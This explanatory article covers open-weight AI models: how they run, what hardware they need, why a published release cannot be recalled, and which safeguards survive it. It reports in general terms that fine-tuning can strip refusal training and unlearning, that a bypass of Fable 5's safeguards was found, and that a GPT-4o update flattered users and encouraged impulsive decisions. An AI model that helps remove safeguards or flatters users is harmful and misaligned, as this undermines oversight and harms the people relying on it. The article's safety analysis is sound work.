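# Open-weight AI models and why their release cannot be undone

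## Open weights, closed models and what it takes to run them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep their main models closed, which means the weights are private and people can use the models only over the internet. Many researchers and businesses prefer open weights because they can study a model, adapt it and keep their data on their own premises. Critics worry that people with harmful aims can use and adapt the models just as freely, and that a developer cannot recall the weights once others have copied them.

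### What a model is and where it runs

A language model produces text through a long series of multiplications. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies those lists by the weights, layer after layer, to get a probability for every token that could come next. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, one of the largest open-weight models, lists 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. A page-long answer therefore takes several hundred passes through all the layers. The weights stay the same throughout and determine how the model behaves, so anyone who has them and a fairly short program to do the multiplication has a working model.

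A closed model runs on the provider's machines. The user's text goes to a server, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests. The provider can screen and log both the request and the model's answer, and charge the user. It can also change any of these steps quickly. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers of closed models keep the ability to update safety filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use or shut the system down.

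Self-hosting a model means running it without a provider. The user downloads the weights and loads them into the memory of a computer they own or rent. No request reaches the developer, and the computer need not be online. Safeguards, which are measures to stop people from using a model for harm, can normally be placed around a model, as with a filter on a server, or inside its weights, as with a trained tendency to refuse. A self-hoster gets only the safeguards in the weights. The developer has none of the powers on Zhang's list and cannot regain them later, a condition known as irrevocability.

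### Degrees of openness

Zhang describes access as a spectrum. At one end, a company uses a model only internally. Further along, it offers a chat website or an API, then downloadable weights, and at the far end, unrestricted release of weights, training data and code. The most important division is between models whose weights are public and those whose weights are not. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line, counting a release as open once the parameters (for most purposes another word for weights) are publicly available, whatever else the developer withholds. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai produced the framework jointly.

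Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The term comes from software, where source code is the human-readable text that programmers write and edit. Weights are closer to the finished program than to its source. Nobody can tell from the weights which documents the model was trained on, or use them to repeat the training.

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024 after two years of consulting experts. The definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must publish the weights, the code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and enough detail about the data for others to build a substantially similar system. The most disputed part of the definition exempts the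 developer from publishing the data itself, because some training data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be put online.

Kimi K3 falls well short of this standard. In its catalogue, the chipmaker NVIDIA lists the size of K3's training data and the way Moonshot collected it as "undisclosed". Yicai Global still used the term "open-source" in its headline *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot's own release materials consistently say "open weight", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted with approval. Large language models that come with weights, code and data are rare. One example is Apertus, which a Swiss consortium published in September 2025.

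### Fine-tuning, distillation and derivatives

Weights are easier to alter than an ordinary finished program. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. Each example adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's output closer to the desired one. Some methods reduce the computation needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Tse and colleagues count adaptation to neglected languages and specialised professional work among the benefits of open weights, but warn that the same procedure can remove a model's safeguards. Providers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own servers, where they can inspect the data and refuse the job.

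Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Usually a smaller model learns from a more capable one, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) explains. Someone puts many questions to the stronger model and uses its answers as training examples. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so it also works on closed models as long as the provider keeps answering. Having the weights helps because the person distilling can then see the probability of every possible next token instead of only the chosen one, which gives the model being trained more information to learn from in each answer.

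A derivative model is made by modifying weights that someone else published. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published several small models made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. These were derivatives of Llama and Qwen, distilled from R1, and anyone could modify them again. This branching helps explain why Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, now hosts more than three million public ones, according to the company's fall 2026 report, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

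### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The modern history of open-weight language models is short, and the files have grown quickly.

| Date of weights | Model | Developer | Parameters in largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Meta (US) | 65 billion |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) | 405 billion |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 671 billion |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 1 trillion |
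| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | about 120 billion |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion |

Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, but within about a week someone had posted a copy publicly. Meta released later versions for general download. DeepSeek-R1 made a wide audience aware that Chinese companies were publishing models near the frontier, the highest capability of any model released by a given date. OpenAI later released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

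Moonshot now usually sells access to a model first and publishes the weights soon after. It put K3.1 Pro on its API on October 23, 2026 and the weights on Hugging Face on November 4, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Among American firms, Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model in early December, when Nvidia was planning to expand its open Nemotron family, according to a CNBC report cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026).

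### Experts and bytes

The Llama models in the table are "dense", meaning that every token passes through every weight. All the models listed from DeepSeek-R1 onwards are mixtures of experts. In this design, most layers contain many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router. For each token, the router scores the experts and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. The division of labour between experts emerges in training, and nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry.

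Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. K3.1 Pro has the same active count. K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and the same fraction of its total parameters would be only 50 billion. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out computing hardware, explains that the active count is higher because two shared experts and the parts of the model outside the experts also work on every token. Even so, each token takes about one twenty-seventh of the computation that a dense model of the same size would need.

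The next token may go to any of the 896 experts, so a computer has to keep all of them in memory to answer at a reasonable speed. The memory a model needs therefore depends on its total parameters, even though the calculation for each token depends largely on the active ones.

That total is easy to turn into bytes. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes:

2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 trillion bytes, or 5.6 terabytes (TB)

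Quantization rounds the weights to coarser numbers that take less room. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 TB

Both figures appear in a report on K3.1 Pro by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Neither quite matches the actual download, which Spheron puts at 1.56 TB for both K3 and K3.1 Pro. The 5.6 TB version is theoretical, because Moonshot published K3 only in a 4-bit format, having trained the model to tolerate the rounding. Some parts of the model, including its vision component, remain in larger formats, so the file is larger than a fully 4-bit version would be.

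### What hardware that implies

Models of this kind run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once and have their own fast memory. The extra 0.16 TB affects the choice of GPU. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 8 × 192 = 1,536 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which is enough for the theoretical file but about 25 GB too little for the real one. Eight of the newer B300s have 8 × 288 = 2,304 GB, which holds the weights and leaves about 743 GB. The software needs much of that remaining memory for its working record of each conversation, which grows with the length of conversations and the number of users. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for running models, describes K3 as barely fitting on such a machine.

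Kimi K3 can run on older chips if there are enough of them. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with SGLang's software, calls for four servers with eight H100s each and also covers Huawei's Ascend chips. Moonshot has published no minimum, but it recommends 64 or more chips for serving many customers, according to the cloud company Northflank.

None of this is household equipment. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, so the weights of K3.1 Pro alone would fill 49 such cards. A hobbyist could instead keep the weights on a disk and load the experts needed for each token. The 104 billion active parameters, at half a byte each, come to 52 GB per token, and a fast consumer drive reads about 10 GB a second. Each token would therefore take roughly five seconds, and a 500-token answer over 40 minutes. Keeping the most-used parts in memory would shorten these times.

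Smaller open-weight models need much less hardware. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss to run on a single 80 GB data-centre GPU. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, which would take 54 GB at 2 bytes each or 13.5 GB at half a byte each, and the smaller version fits on a good gaming card. The company PrismML has compressed the model further. Its derivative, Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B, came out on November 24, 2026 and limits each weight to one of three values ("ternary"). It occupies 5.9 GB, or less than 2 bits per weight, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop; the file for K3.1 Pro is about 260 times as large. In a demonstration described in HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026), the model traced a software bug, wrote a patch and tested it offline, using other programs 180 times.

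Individuals can download the largest open-weight models but can't practically run them on their own hardware. Almost anyone can obtain K3.1 Pro, which fits on a 2 TB drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Running it at a useful speed requires a data-centre machine, which in practice limits its use to companies, universities, governments and people who rent such a machine.

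Renting makes these models easier to run than the hardware list suggests. On November 12, 2026, Spheron was offering a server with eight B300s for $53.92 an hour, though the owner could take the machine back without notice. A month at that rate would cost nearly $39,000, but someone with a single task may need only an afternoon. Heavy use lowers the cost per token. With 64 requests running at once, Spheron measured a cost of $6.65 per million tokens of output from K3.1 Pro, while a lone user pays the same hourly rate for a machine that is mostly idle.

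People who cannot run an open-weight model themselves can often use one through a hosting company, which runs the published weights on its own machines and sells access. The host does not necessarily need the developer's cooperation. The operator in Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* began serving K3 on release day without a partnership with Moonshot, and Willison counted seven providers that day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. As with a closed model, the customer sends text to someone else's server, and the host decides what to filter and log. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. The expertise may be harder to obtain than the computing power, which costs $54 an hour.

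## Why a released model cannot be withdrawn

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to stop, change or monitor the use of copies that other people have already made. The release is irrevocable in this limited sense. The developer can still delete its download page, stop serving the model and publish a corrected version. Anyone who holds a copy can delete it, and a court can order a particular company to stop using one. But the developer has no access to machines it doesn't control, and people with copies don't need anything more from the developer to keep using them.

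A release becomes irrevocable when the first outsider finishes downloading the weights. During the twelve days when Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro only through its API, it could have withdrawn the model as completely as any closed one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists such staged releases among the tools available to developers, who can look for unexpected uses and change their plans while they still have control.

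### What a provider can do after launch

The provider of a closed model checks the user's account, adds standing instructions known as a system prompt, and screens and logs each exchange. It can intervene at each of these steps. Someone with a downloaded copy needs only the weights and a program to run them, and controls both.

| Power over a closed model | How the provider uses it | Why it fails for a downloaded copy |
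|---|---|---|
| Cut access | Its server stops answering | The copy runs on the holder's machine |
| Ban a user | It closes the account | The holder needs no account |
| Filter | Separate software blocks some requests and answers | The holder can leave that software out |
| Monitor | It reads logs of use | No request reaches the developer |
| Patch | It changes the system prompt, filters or weights | The holder decides whether to install a change |
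| Roll back | It puts an earlier version back on the server | The holder keeps the version they downloaded |
| Retire | It stops running the model for good | The holder's file is unaffected |

OpenAI used several of these powers within a few days in April 2025. It rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on a Thursday and Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had concluded by Sunday, from early usage and user feedback, that something was wrong. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem quickly without changing the weights. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users didn't have to install anything, and they couldn't have kept the withdrawn version.

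That August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have repaired in this way. Casper and colleagues draw this contrast and note that people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. At launch, OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that the company would then be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

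If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to be as sycophantic as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published better weights and asked people to switch. Some people would have kept using the old version because they preferred it or hadn't heard of the new one. OpenAI would also have had more trouble noticing the fault. It caught the GPT-4o problem partly by monitoring its own service for two days, and it cannot monitor models running on other people's machines that way.

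### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic exercised a provider's control on a larger scale in June 2026. On June 9, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefence. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access by all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer, because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

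The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. On June 26, the government let Mythos return for a group of US companies and federal agencies, which Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the cut-off.

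If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the same directive could have required it to close its download page and its own service. But anyone who had downloaded the model in the intervening three days could have kept using it, and the new classifier would have protected only those who chose to install it.

Anthropic also gave the vulnerabilities from the Amazon report to other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It found that K2.7 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor. Moonshot generally publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and no directive to a provider could take that ability away from people who already have the weights.

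### Four premises

A released model cannot be withdrawn, for four reasons. A copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch it off remotely. Copies cost almost nothing to make, so nobody can collect them all. They are spread across many jurisdictions, so no single court has authority over all of them. They also keep working as they age, so the developer can't wait for them to expire.

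The best supported of these points is that a copy does not depend on its maker. Weights are numbers in a file, and a file cannot send a message or check a permission by itself. A developer could supply a program that runs the model only with approval from the developer's server, but the holder could use a different program. For instance, vLLM and SGLang can both run Kimi K3. Casper and colleagues similarly say that safety filters supplied with weights are trivial to disable. A developer could encrypt the file and keep the key on its own server, but then it would not have published the weights in any useful sense.

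Copying a model takes far less time and computing than training it. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, or about 240 years on a single chip. A one-gigabit connection can transfer the finished file, which is about 65 GB, in roughly nine minutes. Fewer people are likely to keep a spare copy of a model as large as K3.1 Pro, but one surviving copy is enough to make any number of new ones.

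Less direct evidence exists about where copies are, because Hugging Face's public download counts are not broken down by country. Copies are probably spread widely, given how developers and users pass models on. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, cites the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. A court might in principle recover every copy of an obscure model that had never left one country, but it would first have to learn who had them.

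A model's weights do not change with age, and if run in the same way they will behave in ten years as they do today. But drives fail and software changes, so somebody has to keep making copies and keep them usable. Enthusiasts do this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. One archive, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the model as several generations out of date but stores both the original file and a version converted to a smaller number format.

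### Two removals in 2024

On April 15, 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models whose largest published member was a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B. Within hours, Microsoft deleted the models from GitHub and Hugging Face. In a post quoted by Android Authority, the researchers apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for abusive and otherwise harmful output.

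Several people had downloaded the largest model and uploaded it again before Microsoft deleted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The model has 141 billion parameters, which take up about 282 GB at 2 bytes each. A fast home connection can download that in under 40 minutes, so the few hours it was online were enough time to copy it.

The deletion also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, a hosting company that had just begun offering it, described a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed that a withdrawn model must be toxic. OctoAI kept the model online and had a testing company, Vijil, test it for toxicity. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, where higher is better, against 89.46 for the Mixtral model it was built on, which had remained publicly available throughout. OctoAI was selling access to the model and Vijil was selling tests,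 so the result is not an impartial measure of the model's safety. Microsoft could no longer stop customers from using the model before it had finished its own tests.

The copies have lasted. In May 2026, the commercial host Featherless still had a page for the model, *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024). In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for one of the re-uploads, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

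One model in the family, the 70-billion-parameter version, seems to have stayed private. Microsoft announced it, but a user in the Hugging Face discussion *winner winner chicken dinner* said the researchers had left it out of the first upload. The re-uploader's page links to a copy of the 7-billion-parameter version but not to one of the 70-billion-parameter version. Microsoft could hold that model back because outsiders had apparently never had the chance to download it.

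Runway, a New York company, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, about two years after the model became public. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them had called for withdrawing models that could produce images of child abuse. Runway instead described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

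The removal had little visible effect on supply. A community account on Hugging Face offers the model under its old name and last updated it on September 7, 2024, nine days after Runway's deletion. In November 2025 the site's counter showed 2.36 million downloads for that copy. The counter registers file requests, and automated systems may fetch the same model many times, so the number of people who downloaded it is smaller. The archive that describes the model as generations out of date also has a file whose hash matches Runway's original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and a match means the copy is identical in practice.

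Deleting a model's page removes the most obvious place to get it and breaks any software that fetches the file from the old address, but neither deletion recovered any existing copies. Deletion may also relieve the developer of responsibility for new downloads, though neither company made that argument in its statement.

### Whether a developer can revoke the licence

A developer might instead try to make the copies unlawful. A licence is the copyright owner's permission to do things the owner could otherwise sue over, such as copying and distributing a work. The re-uploaded WizardLM-2 carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI also chose for gpt-oss. *Apache License 2.0* (2004), as reproduced in SPDX's catalogue of standard licence texts, describes its copyright permission as "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Its patent permission is also irrevocable, except that it ends for anyone who files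 a lawsuit alleging that the licensed work infringes a patent. Under these terms, Microsoft could not withdraw the copyright permission from people who had downloaded WizardLM-2. They were free to share it as long as they included the licence and kept the required notices.

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, is much shorter and does not mention duration or revocation. It gives permission to "any person obtaining a copy", on condition that they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a clause-by-clause commentary, explains that the word "hereby" makes this a grant of permission rather than a promise to grant it later. Everyone who receives a copy also gets permission directly from the owner. If Microsoft had used the MIT licence, someone who got WizardLM-2 from a re-uploader would have held the same permission as someone who got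 it from Microsoft.

In 2025 a participant on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list proposed an "Irrevocable MIT License", because the MIT License has no clause on revocation. A lawyer replied in *License Review Submission* (Smith, 2025) that, in his view, an owner cannot revoke the terms for people who have already received software under them. That is one lawyer's opinion, and the law is less clear-cut. *The MIT License, Line by Line* notes that lawyers still debate whether public licences are contracts or one-way permissions. The answer could matter because an owner can generally withdraw a one-way permission more easily than it can get out of a contract.

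Many developers write stricter terms of their own. Some forbid particular uses, and a user who breaks these terms may lose permission to use the model. NTIA cautions that these restrictions can be hard to enforce, since the owner has to discover the violation, identify the person and bring a case in the right country. A large company would probably obey a valid revocation, because it has lawyers and has assets to protect. But someone running the model offline could ignore the revocation, and the model would keep working.

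### Old models and stolen ones

A model can also fall out of use without anyone withdrawing it. The training data for gpt-oss-120b ends in June 2024, so its information becomes more outdated every year, and newer models surpass it. Obsolescence reduces demand for a model but not its capabilities. Someone who can already do what they want with a 2022 image generator doesn't need a better one. An old model can become less dangerous as the world changes, for example when software companies fix the flaws it could once exploit.

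A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a closed model's weights either, so all the powers in the table depend on keeping those weights secure. Unlike released weights, stolen weights may never reach the public, because a thief has reason to keep them secret. The developer also did not choose to release the weights, has given nobody permission to use the stolen copy, and can keep updating and monitoring the version on its own servers.

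The leak of Meta's first Llama model falls between theft and release. Meta had meant the weights only for approved researchers, but after the leak it had no more control over the public copies than if it had published the weights itself.

### What permanence gives users

The same facts protect people who rely on an open-weight model. During the 19 days in June, a business that had built its work around Fable 5 had to switch to another model or wait, through no fault of its own. A business running downloaded weights on its own machines could have carried on. Anthropic's customers still face this risk. Bove lists the possibility that the government could turn the models off again among the concerns about the company's planned stock market listing.

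A self-hoster is also safe from changes they did not ask for. By the time of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. It did not announce the faulty one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Fable 5 also came back slightly altered, with a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. These may be sensible decisions for a provider, but they can disrupt work that depends on consistent answers. A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment next year has even more reason to want an unchanged model.

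Some users care about a model's retirement for less practical reasons. In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, one person said they missed the image generator's colours and less polished look, and asked whether anyone could bring it back. Another user replied with a link to a list of unofficial copies. If Stable Diffusion 2.1 had been a closed model, only its owner could have brought it back.

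A model that can't be withdrawn keeps its faults as well as its strengths. Users who host a model themselves have to install updates or fix its faults on their own, and they also have to pay for the hardware and keep it running. People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company get part of the benefit of permanence. Their host can raise prices or drop the model, but they can move to another host or a rented server and keep using the same weights.

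### When a few hosts run the model

Irrevocability matters less in practice for very large models. Hardly anyone can run K3.1 Pro at home, so most people have to use it through Moonshot or a hosting company. If all those companies stopped serving it, most use would end, even if copies remained on hard drives. NTIA says that a model's size and popularity affect how well takedown requests work, because large and popular models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. It also quotes GitHub's comment that most material posted on the public internet stays obscure unless a platform helps spread it.

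This objection is right about how much withdrawal could reduce use. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies remain. But the hosts decide whether to end service. WizardLM-2 stayed online at OctoAI after Microsoft publicly withdrew it, and hosts began selling access to Kimi K3 on its release day, possibly without an agreement with Moonshot. A developer can ask hosts to stop, but under a licence like Apache 2.0 they can refuse unless a government compels them.

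Pressure on one host can also lead users to move models to another. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models made to imitate real people. 404 Media had shown that people were using the site to make pornography of others without their consent. Before the ban took effect, users organised an archiving effort on the chat service Discord, and more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face. Such image models are usually small files that volunteers can move easily. Archiving a language model as large as K3.1 Pro would require people with more storage, and a new host would need expensive machines to run it.

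Companies that host a model and sell its answers can stop offering it, but companies that rent out servers don't need to know which weights a customer loads. If every host dropped K3.1 Pro, someone with the file and the necessary skills could still rent a server and run it there. The model also becomes easier to run over time, because the file stays the same size while newer chips hold more memory.

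If hosts withdrew a model, this would prevent some kinds of harm more than others. A chatbot that encourages people's worst impulses does more damage the more people use it, so removing it from the main hosts would prevent most of the harm. But a group planning a single cyberattack needs only one working copy and a few hours on a rented machine. Withdrawal would least affect the well-resourced actors whom Tse and colleagues expect to misuse the largest models.

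## Which safeguards survive release

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can leave out the provider's filters, logs and account bans, so only the safeguards in the weights survive release, and further training can remove those too. Developers can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, try to remove dangerous knowledge from it, or keep that knowledge out of its training data. In published tests, refusals and knowledge removal have usually failed after a small amount of further training. Data filtering has withstood much more, but it protects against only some kinds of misuse.

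### Guard models

Some developers publish a separate guard model alongside their main one to check requests and answers, as a provider's filter would. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all done so, according to Casper and colleagues.

Tse and colleagues consider such add-ons useful even though users can leave them out, because they prevent accidents, deter unskilled attackers and give businesses a starting point for their own safety systems. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on open weights has good reason to keep the guard switched on, but a fraudster can run the model without it.

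### Refusal training

A language model first learns from a large body of text during pretraining. Developers then train it further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. This later training changes what the model tends to say but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so someone with the weights can train the refusals back out and use that knowledge.

In a test before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering its general abilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

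People can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets eroded a model's safety training, so a company adapting a model to its own work may lose some refusals without noticing. Only one person needs the skill to remove refusals on purpose, because that person can upload the modified model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues estimate that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

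### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model. One of the better-tested methods, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity but harmless text affects it as before. The model then answers questions about the dangerous subject badly and other questions normally.

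Unlearning seems to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject defeated leading unlearning methods. Those examples could not have taught the model the missing facts, so it must still have had them.

Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare a model for such attacks. In a common version, the developer repeatedly imitates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is less effective. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, where each step adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. One weakness is that developers have trained each model against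 a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

Developers have shown little sign of using these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training.

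### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach the model that subject, which takes more data and training than reviving knowledge it already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models all had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, but the training data for some excluded text on the biology most relevant to weapons.

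The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. A small AI classifier could then check which of the remaining documents were about dangerous biology. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed words, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

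The researchers measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

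O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of science that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

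Ten thousand steps still require little computing power. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost roughly $230 at the price Spheron charges for newer chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get than the computing power. The question set and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and an attacker wanting truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much of that material an attack would require.

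Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models did well when given each question with the abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

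How much this matters depends on what the model adds to a document the attacker already has. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. But human experts search the literature better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect models also search better when they know the subject, so a filtered model would be at a disadvantage even with a search engine. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

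OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company screened the pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It had not made that cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. When Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and compared them, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

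The two findings conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues discarded everything their filter caught, whereas halving a dataset leaves the model the other half to learn from, and scientific texts repeat one another. The comparison with o4-mini shows that reducing the data did little, but not what removing all of it would have done. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, without harming useful abilities.

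A bigger uncertainty is whether filtering would work on much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models need fewer examples to learn a fact. A filter that misses one document in a hundred might therefore be good enough for a small model but not for a large one.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has done much worse against unwanted tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two projects that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. After normal safety training, the models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned versions of one of these models, filtering gave no consistent advantage.

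They suspect that the difference comes from how a model acquires knowledge and tendencies. Precise scientific facts, such as how a particular virus behaves, appear in only a small share of documents, and a model can't learn them without those documents. A tendency doesn't depend on particular facts. An insult takes only ordinary vocabulary, and a model that has learned to follow instructions can follow harmful ones too. Removing enough documents to make compliance impossible would also make the model useless. A model may even need to have read about harmful behaviour to recognise what it should refuse.

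The breadth of the filtered subject also seems to matter. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give durable protection, but filtering out a niche topic does not. This is probably because a model trained on the rest of virology, say, can infer much of a missing topic or learn it from a few examples.

Removing a whole field has an obvious cost, because a model that knows no virology is also less use to people developing vaccines.

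### Modules that a developer can remove

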